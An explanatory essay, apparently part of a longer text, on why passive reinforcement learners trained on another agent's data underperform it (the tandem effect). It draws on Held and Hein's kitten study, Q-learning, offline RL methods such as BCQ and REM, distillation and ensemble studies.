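# Why learners trained on another agent's experience underperform the agent that generated it

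## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

An active agent learns from data produced by its own actions, while a passive agent learns only from another agent's data. When the two have the same design and learn from the same data, the passive agent's shortfall in performance is called the tandem effect. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the name from the tandem bicycle, whose two riders travel the same route although only the front one steers. They modelled their study on a kitten experiment published in 1963 by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein.

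Held and Hein kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark except during experimental sessions. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked freely and pulled the other along through a mechanical linkage, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*). Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten would stretch out its paws towards an approaching surface, blink at an approaching object, and avoid the deep side of a "visual cliff", a transparent surface with a solid floor just under one half and an apparent drop under the other. The kittens that had walked passed these tests, while those that had been pulled failed.

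Ostrovski and colleagues write that only the walking kittens acquired adequate visual acuity, but Held and Hein did not measure acuity, or sharpness of sight. Their title refers to "visually guided behavior", and each of their tests required a movement in response to something seen. Widmer, O'Toole and Keller (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, describe the result as a failure to use vision to guide movement. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has argued that the two kittens may have had the same visual experiences, but that the rider had no chance to connect them with commands to its muscles. Work on human infants makes this plausible. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, report that six-month-olds who cannot yet crawl stretch out their arms when an adult lowers them towards the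 shallow side of the cliff, but not towards the deep side. They can evidently tell the depths apart, yet they land happily on the deep side, so failing the cliff test does not show that an animal cannot see the drop.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the kitten result. In 1988 Walk, Shepherd and Miller tested two groups of kittens that had not walked. Some could start a motorised go-cart by lifting their heads, and others sat still in front of toy cars racing round a track. Both groups passed the cliff test, and the experimenters concluded that attention mattered and walking did not. Bermejo and colleagues are less sure, because these kittens moved their heads freely and often, and may have learned about depth that way. An earlier result from Held's group is also hard to explain by boredom alone. Each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode, and it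 later passed the cliff test with the first eye but failed with the second.

A further difficulty with the carousel matters more for the comparison with machines. Both kittens had the same view, but the rider could also move its legs, and those movements had no connection with what it saw. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, raise this point against a later version with mice in virtual reality, in which the passive mouse saw a display that another mouse controlled. The passive mouse lacked control, and its own movements also didn't match what it saw. Either could have held back its development. To separate the two, Froese and Ortiz-Garin fixed two hand-held sensors to one sliding bar. One person moved the bar while the other let a hand ride along, and each judged from the vibrations which of two objects was wider. Across 35 pairs, the active participants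 were right 71% of the time and the passive ones 72%, a difference well within chance. Several participants had solved the task by counting seconds, and nobody received feedback on their answers, so this is weak evidence about learning. It does show how an apparent advantage of activity might shrink once both parties receive the same information.

With artificial agents, an experimenter can record every situation one agent encounters, the action it takes and what follows, and then give the whole record to a passive agent. If the passive agent still performs worse, the cause must be something other than a missing part of the experience.

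### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses a numerical score to learn which actions to take. Suppose a robot at a junction has to reach its charging dock. The left turn leads down a corridor to the dock, and the right turn leads to a dead end, from which the robot has to come back. The *reward* is the score for each step, here 10 for docking and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "at the junction, turn left nine times in ten".

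Reward alone does not tell the robot what a left turn is worth, since the turn itself earns nothing. For that it needs the *action value*, written Q. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard definition, the total reward to expect from choosing action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

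The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot chooses well after its first move. Turning left brings the 10 points one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Turning right takes two extra steps, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The robot does not know these numbers at the start. *Q-learning* is a way of estimating them from single steps of experience. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in situation *s′*, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target:

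$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the estimate for turning left is 4 and the best estimate in the corridor is 10. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so with a step size α of one half, the estimate rises from 4 to 6.5. The agent usually stores its recent steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches drawn from it, so the robot can still learn on Thursday from a turn it took on Monday.

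The target in this formula is calculated partly from the highest estimate available. Using estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. Say the corridor has a side door that the robot has never tried, and the robot wrongly estimates its value at 20. The target for turning left is now 18, so the error also affects the estimate one step earlier. The wrong value for the door is an extrapolation error, which is a wrong estimate for something that appears rarely or never in the data. A robot that acts on its own estimates will soon go through the door, find nothing and lower the number. A passive robot can't correct the same error until some other robot tries the door.

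Our robot can keep its estimates in a table. A video game has far too many screens for that, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. The network makes learning practical because it generalises from one screen to similar ones. For the same reason, adjusting the estimates for one situation also shifts the estimates for others, including some that never appear in the data.

How often the data include an unpromising action depends on how the acting agent explores. Under *epsilon-greedy* exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1 and there are two possible turns, a robot that favours left will still turn right in about 50 of every 1,000 visits to the junction, whereas if ε were zero, the data would contain no right turns.

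Data are *on-policy* if the learner's current behaviour produced them, and *off-policy* otherwise. The robot's trips this morning are on-policy. Its trips from last month, before it learned to prefer left, are off-policy, and so are the trips of a different robot. The same words also describe methods. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) calls learning on-policy when the agent follows the same policy it is evaluating. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classes Q-learning as an off-policy method and the closely related SARSA as an on-policy one. SARSA builds its target from the next action the agent actually took, mistakes included, whereas Q-learning uses the next action it estimates to be best, regardless of which agent produced the data.

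The tandem effect is puzzling because Q-learning was designed to work with data from another policy. Even an active agent with a replay buffer trains largely on data generated by earlier versions of itself. If the learner stores its value estimates in a table, and every action is tried often enough in every situation, it should not matter which agent chose the actions.

### Learning from someone else's record

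In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent does not act while it learns. It has to improve its policy using only a fixed dataset of situations, actions, rewards and next situations. An engineer might copy a month of the first robot's logs to a second robot and train it overnight without letting it move.

*Behaviour cloning* uses the same logs but ignores the rewards. It trains a model, by supervised learning, to predict which action the recorded agent, the teacher, took in each situation. If the logs show 950 left turns at the junction and 50 right turns, a well-trained clone will also turn right about one time in twenty. An offline reinforcement learner could work out from the rewards that the right turns wasted time, but it has to estimate action values to do so, which exposes it to extrapolation errors that don't affect the clone.

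Language models fit into this scheme with little change. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The situation is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the model's probabilities over possible next tokens are its policy. *Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, trains a model further to reproduce given texts token by token. For a prompt *x* and a given response with tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the training lowers

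$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\right)$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the prompt asks for a polite way to decline an invitation and the given response begins "Thank you, but", the training raises the probability of "Thank" after the prompt, then of "you" after "Thank", and so on. When another model wrote the response, this is behaviour cloning, with that model as the teacher. At each position the student continues the teacher's earlier words, never words of its own.

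*Distillation* is the broader name for training a student to match a teacher's outputs. Ostrovski and colleagues describe one form of it as regressing one network's outputs towards another's. For language models, the outputs can be either the teacher's probabilities or its finished text. For example, the teacher might continue "My favourite season is" with spring 40% of the time, autumn 35%, summer 20% and winter 5%. A single sampled text contains only one of these words, but a student trained on the probabilities learns about all four at once, including how unlikely winter is. People also use the word for plain SFT on text that a teacher wrote, so you can't tell from the word alone how much information the student received. You also can't tell who wrote the text, because in on-policy distillation the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each token.

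### What "underperform" can mean

The claim that a student underperforms is incomplete until one knows what it underperforms, and researchers use at least three yardsticks.

One comparison is with an identical active learner. Two copies of the robot's network train on the same logs, but only one of them drives, and the other docks less often when tested. Network size can't explain the gap because the copies are the same size, and poor logs can't explain it because the driver learned from them. The remaining difference is how the data relate to each learner's own mistakes, since only the driver's mistakes shape what goes into the logs. The tandem experiments use this comparison, which is the only one of the three that isolates the effect of not acting.

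Comparing a student with a larger teacher is a much less precise way to measure the effect of passive learning. Suppose a small language model trained on a big one's outputs answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, while the big one answers 80%. Some of the 20-point gap may come from the student's size and would remain however it had learned. The teacher may also have used knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs. Measuring how much passive learning lowers the student's score would require a third model, as small as the student, that had learned from its own practice.

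Training can also leave the student worse than it was before. Suppose it answered 65% of the questions before training and 60% afterwards. The student's size can't explain the drop, since the same network had already done better, and the teacher's higher score is irrelevant to it. The training has done damage, perhaps by overwriting skills the student had, or by teaching it to imitate a style of text that it cannot sustain alone. The kittens offer a loose parallel, because passive experience itself seems to have done them some harm. Bermejo and colleagues report that when Held's group let kittens walk after a period of being carried, they needed more hours to acquire a simple visual response than kittens that had walked from the beginning.

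Fixing one of these shortfalls may not fix another. A bigger student might match its teacher more closely but still lose skills it had before training, and a wider range of recorded actions will not help a network that is too small to use them.

These measures apply to dispositions as well as skills. A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model chooses, such as avoiding harm even when that makes it do somewhat worse at its task. A student could match its teacher's score on every ordinary question and still choose a profitable but harmful option that the teacher would have refused.

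## Tandem learning: identical networks and data, unequal results

Researchers observed the tandem effect before it had that name. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested whether standard off-policy methods could learn from a fixed batch of data. Their main test case was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each action sets how hard to drive each joint, which can vary continuously, so they used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. DDPG trains one network to estimate action values and another to output actions with high estimates.

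Passive DDPG agents learned from three kinds of data. In the *final buffer* test, an active agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and a passive agent then learned from the whole record. In the *concurrent* test, the active agent used less noise, and the passive agent learned alongside it from the same growing record. In the *imitation* test, the passive agent learned from a million steps generated by an expert agent that had already finished training.

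Each time, the passive agent did much worse than the agent that produced the data. The concurrent result is the most surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap was large in every trial. The passive agent also did badly on the noisy final buffer, so broad data didn't solve the problem. With expert data, it soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

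Fujimoto and colleagues attributed these failures to extrapolation error, which can arise when the batch contains nothing similar to the action whose value the agent needs. It can also arise when an action's outcome is random and the batch has too few examples to estimate the probabilities accurately. Finally, the batch may contain the right examples in the wrong proportions. Training gives more weight to what the recorded agent did often, but the learner needs accurate values for what it will do itself.

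### One stream of data, two agents

Ostrovski and colleagues turned the concurrent test into a general method. Most of their agents were versions of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which uses Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari games from the screen image. They used the Double-DQN variant, whose targets are less prone to overestimation.

In the basic tandem setup, two Double-DQN networks start from different random weights. The active agent plays, and a replay buffer stores its most recent million transitions, each recording a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. Both networks train on the same batches from this buffer in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests, and nothing from the tests enters the buffer. Each run lasts 200 million frames of play, with a test after every million.

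Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for its partner. The experimenters saw the same failure on small control problems, on a set of miniature Atari-like games, and with R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later found it in agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it.

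Halfway through training, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of the situations in the data, on average across the 57 games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the active agent's top-ranked action but different for the alternatives. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew as training went on. They can't be the whole explanation, since the passive agent did badly in many more games than that. The 75% figure also includes situations in which the choice hardly matters. Pong has only three actions, and many moves have no lasting consequences, which may be why passive agents did better at it than at most games.

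The *forked tandem* setup rules out unlucky starting weights as the explanation for the passive agent's poor performance. One agent trains normally for part of the run and is then copied. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the data the original produces. The copy therefore starts as a skilled player and learns from data generated by exactly its own starting policy. Even so, its performance collapsed soon after the fork in all but the easiest games.

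When the copy is forked, the data are on-policy for it. They become off-policy as soon as an update changes the copy's preferences, because the original goes on playing as before. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly such changes happen. In a typical DQN run, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of situations, although each update used only 32 transitions. When more than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates a change of that size would take, their median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of situations. Schaul and colleagues think this churn partly explains the tandem effect. Every update shifts many preferences more or less by accident, and a passive agent never gets data about the results of its new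 preferences.

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three causes that might work together: bootstrapping, the distribution of the data, and *function approximation* (estimating values with a network instead of a table).

### Bootstrapping: identical targets still leave a gap

Bootstrapping can spread the passive agent's overestimates to earlier situations. To find out how much this matters, the experimenters replaced parts of the passive agent's targets with the active agent's estimates.

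A Double-DQN target uses two versions of the network. The current version, *Q*, picks the best action in the next situation, and an older copy, *Q̄*, supplies that action's value. With A for active and P for passive, there are four possible rules for training the passive network:

$$Q_P(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases} r+\gamma\,\bar Q_P\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_P(s',a')\right) & \text{ordinary tandem}\\[4pt] r+\gamma\,\bar Q_A\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_P(s',a')\right) & \text{active agent's values}\\[4pt] r+\gamma\,\bar Q_P\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\right) & \text{active agent's choice}\\[4pt] r+\gamma\,\bar Q_A\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\right) & \text{both} \end{cases}$$

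Here "arg max" means the action with the highest estimate. In the earlier example of the robot in the corridor, suppose γ is 0.9 and the step that brought it there earned no reward. Both networks estimate the value of driving on to the dock at 10. The active network estimates the side door at 2, and the passive one overestimates it at 20. For simplicity, each network's older copy gives the same estimates as the current one.

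| Which network picks the next action | Which network supplies its value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (door) | Passive | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Passive (door) | Active | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Active (dock) | Passive | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Active (dock) | Active | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Under the last rule, both networks receive the same situations, actions and targets throughout training. The active agent learned to play well from this sequence, but the passive agent failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. None of the substitutions closed more than a small part of the gap. When the active network supplied the target values, however, the passive network no longer overestimated relative to the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the tandem effect but does not cause it.

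Two identical networks can end up very different after training on the same data because each target corrects the estimate for only one action, the one that the active agent took. If the robot's log shows a left turn at the junction, the target corrects the value of the left turn. The network also outputs a value for the right turn, which depends on its starting weights and on what it has learned from other situations. Two networks can therefore fit every target equally well and still differ widely in these other outputs. In a test, the passive agent picks the action with the highest value, even if no target has corrected that value. The active agent overestimates some actions too, but it then takes them, so the data soon include those actions, while they may never include the ones that the passive agent overestimates.

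### Data: actions that the record rarely contains

Training can easily miss a harmful error. Suppose a game has 18 possible actions, and the active agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01, so it picks at random from all 18 in one step out of a hundred. It then takes any particular non-greedy action with probability 0.01/18, or about once in 1,800 visits to the same situation.

Now suppose the greedy action is worth 10 and one of the rare actions is worth 8, but the passive network values the rare one at 11. Training tries to lower the average squared error, and this mistake adds very little to it:

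$$\frac{0.01}{18}\times(11-8)^2=\frac{9}{1800}=0.005$$

An error of just 0.07 in the value of the greedy action would add about as much without changing the agent's behaviour. Because of the error on the rare action, the passive agent takes an action worth 8 instead of one worth 10 whenever it reaches this situation.

There are also 17 rare actions, and one bad overestimate among them is enough to make the two networks disagree. If each action had an independent 5% chance of being estimated above 10, the chance of at least one such estimate would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. This makes it less surprising that the networks disagree in most situations.

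The example assumes that the active agent's greedy action stays the same. During normal training it often changes, so the data contain more variety than random exploration alone would provide. When Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after a short initial phase, DQN still learned well in many games. The frozen policy in a forked tandem fits the example better, because its greedy actions never change.

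If rare actions are the problem, more exploration by the active agent should help the passive one. Ostrovski and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. The more randomly the active agent played, the closer the passive agent's score came to the active agent's. They compared relative scores because too much random play also harms the active agent in games that need precise control. They also tried "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, but this made no substantial difference to the gap. Sticky actions make the game less predictable, but they should not lead the active agent to choose actions it would otherwise avoid.

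A bigger replay buffer also gives the passive agent more varied data. The experimenters let the passive agent train on a longer stretch of the active agent's history, while the active agent still trained on its latest million transitions. This helped somewhat but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

The forked setup made it possible to compare variety in transitions with variety in policies. With a *frozen policy*, the original agent kept playing without learning, which supplied an endless stream of new transitions from a single policy. With a *frozen buffer*, the copy trained only on the last million transitions before the fork. This was far less data, but it came from many slightly different policies because the original agent was still learning. The copy's performance collapsed in both cases, though more slowly with the frozen buffer. In a third version, called "Groundhog day",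 the original agent repeatedly trained for a million steps and then returned to its weights at the fork, which gave the copy an endless supply of data from a changing policy. The copy did better than with the frozen policy, but not clearly better than with the frozen buffer.

These results suggest that variety among the policies matters more than the number of transitions. Letting the passive agent add some of its own play to the data also narrows the gap considerably. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a related drop in performance in groups of agents that share their data, where each member generates only a small part of what it learns from.

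### Function approximation: what a network does with the gaps

Training a network on recorded actions also shifts its estimates for unrecorded ones. To see whether this alone could cause a collapse, Ostrovski and colleagues removed bootstrapping. In the forked setup, they trained the copy to predict the Monte Carlo return, which is the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action. This is ordinary supervised learning, with targets that contain no network estimates and require no search for the best action.

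Training made the copy's predictions for the recorded play more accurate, but when the copy acted on those predictions, its play collapsed as badly as before. Training it with SARSA, which estimates the value of the recorded policy, had the same result. To test whether the copied weights were a poor starting point for this task, the experimenters also trained the passive network from fresh random weights. It learned to predict returns about as accurately, but it never played better than an agent choosing at random.

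An agent can evidently make good predictions about expert play without being able to play. In almost every situation, the data show the outcome of only one action, so a network could get a low average error by predicting nearly the same return for every action. Its choice of action would then depend on tiny, meaningless differences between those predictions.

*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) repeated part of this experiment and found a somewhat larger role for Q-learning than the original results suggested. It compared Q-learning with regression on Monte Carlo returns and with a method that estimates the value of the recorded policy without taking a maximum. Performance fell after the fork with all three, but on most games it fell less with the two alternatives than with Q-learning. Bootstrapping from the highest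 estimate thus seems to make the collapse worse, which fits its role as an amplifier.

Another possible explanation is a fall in the network's *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent features its last hidden layer computes. Earlier work had linked this fall to poor offline performance, and one proposed cause was repeated training on the same data. Tandem learning is a good test of this idea because both agents reuse the data equally. Gulcehre and colleagues found a lower rank in the passive agent with each of two optimisers (procedures that turn errors into changes of the weights), Adam and RMSProp. But the difference in rank was too small to account for the difference in scores. In the forked tests, the rank stayed level under Q-learning while performance collapsed, and it rose under the other two methods while performance fell.

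Ostrovski and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Both agents scored higher with Adam than with RMSProp, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Too little training did not explain the gap either, because the passive network did worse when it received two or four updates for each of its partner's.

Their evidence on the shape of the network is less clear. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, they report a smaller gap for wider networks, which have more units per layer, and a larger gap for deeper networks, which have more layers. They suggest that wide networks have less need to treat different actions alike. But in their appendix, which covers four such tasks, they report the opposite for both width and depth, yet describe these results as agreeing with CartPole. Schaul and colleagues found more churn when they trained more of a network's layers, which fits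 the main text's claim about depth, but there is no such support for the claim about width.

One experiment varied how many layers of its network the passive agent trained. The two agents shared the lower layers, which only the active agent trained, and the passive agent trained its own upper layers. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent did. When it trained only the last of its five layers, it matched the active agent.

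Shared layers might help simply because they contain what the active agent has learned about the game. The forked version of the test avoids this objection because the copy starts with all of the original's layers, and the experimenters vary only how many stay fixed. The collapse was much milder when only the last layer could change, and almost equally severe in every other version. The last layer is linear, meaning it computes each action's value as a weighted sum of fixed features. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, churn also dropped sharply when they froze everything below the last layer.

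The passive agent did much better in another experiment, in which Ostrovski and colleagues trained it to reproduce all of its partner's outputs in each recorded situation. The gap between the two agents shrank greatly, and in some games it disappeared. This form of distillation supplies a target for every action, whereas Q-learning supplies one only for the action taken. In the example with 18 actions, valuing the rare one at 11 instead of 8 would now add 9/18, or 0.5, to the average squared error, a hundred times as much as before.

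This result also shows that the passive network could represent a good policy. It had mostly lacked information about the actions the active agent did not take. The reason a gap remained in some games is less certain. Distillation still supplies no targets for situations the active agent never visits, and small errors may lead the passive agent into them.

These results led Ostrovski and colleagues to the working conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something explicitly restrains it. Two lines of research that began in 2019 help show how far this conjecture holds.

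### Keeping the learner to recorded actions

If errors about unrecorded actions cause the trouble, one solution is to stop the agent from choosing such actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had already proposed this in the paper that described the concurrent test. Their *batch-constrained Q-learning* is ordinary Q-learning with one change. When the agent looks for the best action in the next situation, it considers only actions that the batch, 𝓑, contains for that situation:

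$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}}Q(s',a')\right]$$

If no robot has ever gone through the side door, the door's imaginary value of 20 never enters a target, and the robot never picks that door.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for agents that use a table, the method converges to the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The proof applies to *deterministic* problems, in which an action taken in a given situation always has the same result. It also requires a coherent batch, in which every situation that a recorded step leads to has a recorded continuation, unless the task ends there. Complete trajectories satisfy this condition automatically. The proof also relies on the usual requirements on step sizes and repeated sampling of the batch.

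The proof relies on determinism. In a deterministic problem, a single example shows everything about what an action does, so the constrained learner has accurate information about every action it may choose and makes no extrapolation errors. From any situation in the batch, it will do at least as well as the agent that produced the data, because that agent's actions are all among its options. It can also do better by combining parts of different trajectories. Suppose one robot took a short route to a junction and then turned the wrong way, while another took a long route there and turned correctly. The learner can take the short route and then make the correct turn.

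The guarantee is weaker when outcomes are random. If the batch contains only one lottery ticket purchase, and that ticket won, a constrained agent will buy tickets. In general, the agent might need infinitely many examples to learn the true odds.

In large problems, hardly any situation occurs twice, so the agent cannot look up which actions the batch contains. For these problems, the researchers built BCQ, a version with neural networks that trains a generative model on the batch to propose actions the recorded agent might plausibly have taken. The agent may adjust the proposals slightly, and then takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is much the same as behaviour cloning when there is a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

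BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that had produced the data in all three of the original tests, and again in a fourth, where the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. Behaviour cloning did better on clean expert data, as expected, but poorly on the noisy demonstrations. The proof does not cover the networks in BCQ, so the evidence for its success is only experimental. Still, these results show that a passive agent can match the agent that generated its data if it stays close to what the data cover.

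### Training on a DQN agent's whole history

*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Rishabh Agarwal, Dale Schuurmans and Mohammad Norouzi, reports a result that seems at first to contradict the tandem effect. New agents trained, without playing, on the complete training history of a DQN agent on each of 60 Atari games. Each history contained 50 million transitions, or 200 million frames. Some of the new agents surpassed the fully trained DQN that had produced the data.

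The best of them used Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), which trains a network on random weighted averages of its many value estimates. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the fully trained DQN scores 100%, REM reached a median of 123.8% and beat the original agent in 49 of the 60 games. But REM is a different algorithm from the one that produced the data, so its score doesn't measure the effect of passive learning alone. The offline DQN is closer to a tandem comparison because it used the same method as the original agent. It reached a median of 83.4% and beat the original in only 17 games, so the passive agent usually still did worse, though by a much smaller margin than in the tandem experiments.

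Changing the algorithm alone doesn't reliably remove the tandem effect. Ostrovski and colleagues tried QR-DQN, which estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of their average and had also done well on the DQN histories. As the passive partner of a Double-DQN, it outperformed the active agent in Breakout and matched it in Space Invaders, but in Pong and Seaquest it was less stable than an ordinary passive agent or fell further behind.

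The data probably explain more of the difference. A full history ranges from clumsy early play to competent later play, and a new agent can draw on all of it from the start. In the tandem experiments, both agents trained only on a moving window of a million transitions. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether size matters by keeping a random part of each history. With 10% of the data, REM and QR-DQN still performed roughly as well as the fully trained DQN, but with 1% they fell well short.

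Dataset size isn't the only factor, however. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps, froze it, and used it to collect 10 million new transitions on each of nine Atari games. Passive agents using DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly on these data. QR-DQN did best, but it still generally scored below the frozen policy acting with exploration noise. Yet 10% of a full history is only 5 million transitions, half as many as these agents had. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a sample from many policies can be more useful than a larger one from a single policy.

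The frozen policy in this benchmark acted at random 20% of the time in four episodes out of five, and 0.1% of the time in the rest. In a game with 18 actions, each non-greedy action would come up about once in 112 visits to a situation, some 16 times as often as in the earlier worked example. Even this much randomness was not enough. An isolated random move shows what happens after one departure from the policy, and the next greedy move often undoes it. An agent at a different stage of training plays whole stretches of the game differently, so its data also show where a different way of playing leads.

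A version of BCQ for games with a fixed set of actions outperformed every other method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the frozen policy without its noise. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. BCQ's constraint prevents a collapse but leaves the agent little room to improve when the data contain few alternatives.

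Later, larger experiments support this account. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports 6,750 training runs in six environments. It measures a dataset's coverage by the number of distinct situation-action pairs and its quality by the average return. DQN and its close relatives needed high coverage to find a good policy. Methods that keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour also did well on low-coverage data if its quality was high, and behaviour cloning did about as well as the best of them on such data.

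In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), offline DQN needed some coverage to learn reliably, even when the data came from nearly optimal play. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, was more robust and gained little from extra coverage. The conjecture about instability therefore seems to hold best for agents that choose freely among all actions after training on narrow data.

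Wide coverage can be very hard to get without learning along the way. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for problems small enough for a table, so that errors of generalisation play no part. Suppose someone must choose the data-collecting policy in advance and can't change it in the light of what it finds. Even with the best such choice, the number of episodes needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

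$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

where *A* is the number of actions, *S* the number of situations and *H* the length of an episode. In this formula, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible policy and has nothing to do with exploration.

In a maze where only one sequence of 20 left and right turns leads to the exit and any wrong turn ends the attempt, a robot that turns at random will get out about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). An active learner can remember which turns let it continue and work out the route one junction at a time. In a tandem experiment, the active agent has already done this searching, and its passive partner gets the route in the data. But the data may lack evidence about the wrong turns that only the passive agent is inclined to take.

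## How much of its own experience a learner needs

When an active agent makes a mistake, the result becomes part of its training data. Suppose the robot in the corridor still values the untried side door at 20 and the way to the dock at 10. It goes through the door, finds an empty cupboard and gets no reward. With a step size of one half, the door's value falls to 10, and a second visit lowers it to 5. After that, the robot heads for the dock. A passive robot with the same wrong estimate would go through the door in every test, but its test runs never enter the training data, so its estimate stays at 20.

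*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this loop *corrective feedback* and defines it for one-step problems, in which each action immediately earns its full reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick actions it overrates, see what they really earn and lower its estimates. But it avoids actions it underrates, so it needs some random exploration to find out that they are better than it thought.

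Even an active agent can lose this feedback when it bootstraps. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a small tree with seven situations, two actions in each, and rewards only at the bottom. Every attempt starts at the top, so the agent visits the top far more often than any one situation at the bottom. But it calculates the top's value from its estimates lower down, and if one of those is wrong, further visits to the top only copy the error upwards. In an experiment on another small problem, errors tended to grow in situations the agent visited often, even though the training data included every possible transition. They also proved that the number of updates Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their remedy gives more weight to transitions whose targets are probably accurate. On a set of robotic manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher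 than that of a standard method.

### Mixing in self-generated data

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much of its own data a passive agent needs. They let both agents play and fill their own replay buffers. The active agent trained as usual, while the other, still called passive, trained on a random mixture from both buffers. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the mixture was the passive agent's own data, or about three to six transitions in a batch of 32, and it disappeared at 50%.

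However, these percentages describe the make-up of the training batches, not the amount of play. The passive agent was filling its own buffer, so even at 10% it could draw on a large and constantly renewed supply. The mixture also came from two different players, which probably widened its coverage. The experiment shows that some self-generated data can stabilise a learner, but it doesn't establish whether the learner needed its *own* data or just more varied data.

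### The curse of diversity

Lin and colleagues separated these two possibilities while studying ensembles of ten agents, which researchers use for exploration because ten different players should discover more than one would. In each episode, one randomly chosen member plays and all ten learn from a shared buffer, so each member generates only about a tenth of its training data.

Lin and colleagues compared the members of an ensemble with a single agent that had a network of the same size and trained on the same amount of data, all of which it generated itself. They used Double-DQN agents on 55 Atari games and a method for continuous actions on four simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo suite. Individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the games and in three of the four robot tasks. They call this effect the *curse of diversity*.

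Earlier researchers had mostly missed the members' poor individual performance because they often tested only the ensemble's joint decisions. The ensemble votes on each action in Atari games and averages its members' actions in the robot tasks. If six of ten members choose the right action and the other four choose four different wrong ones, the vote is correct even though 40% of the members are mistaken. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members did significantly worse than that agent when they played alone. The ensemble's advantage in those games therefore came mostly from voting and much less from better exploration.

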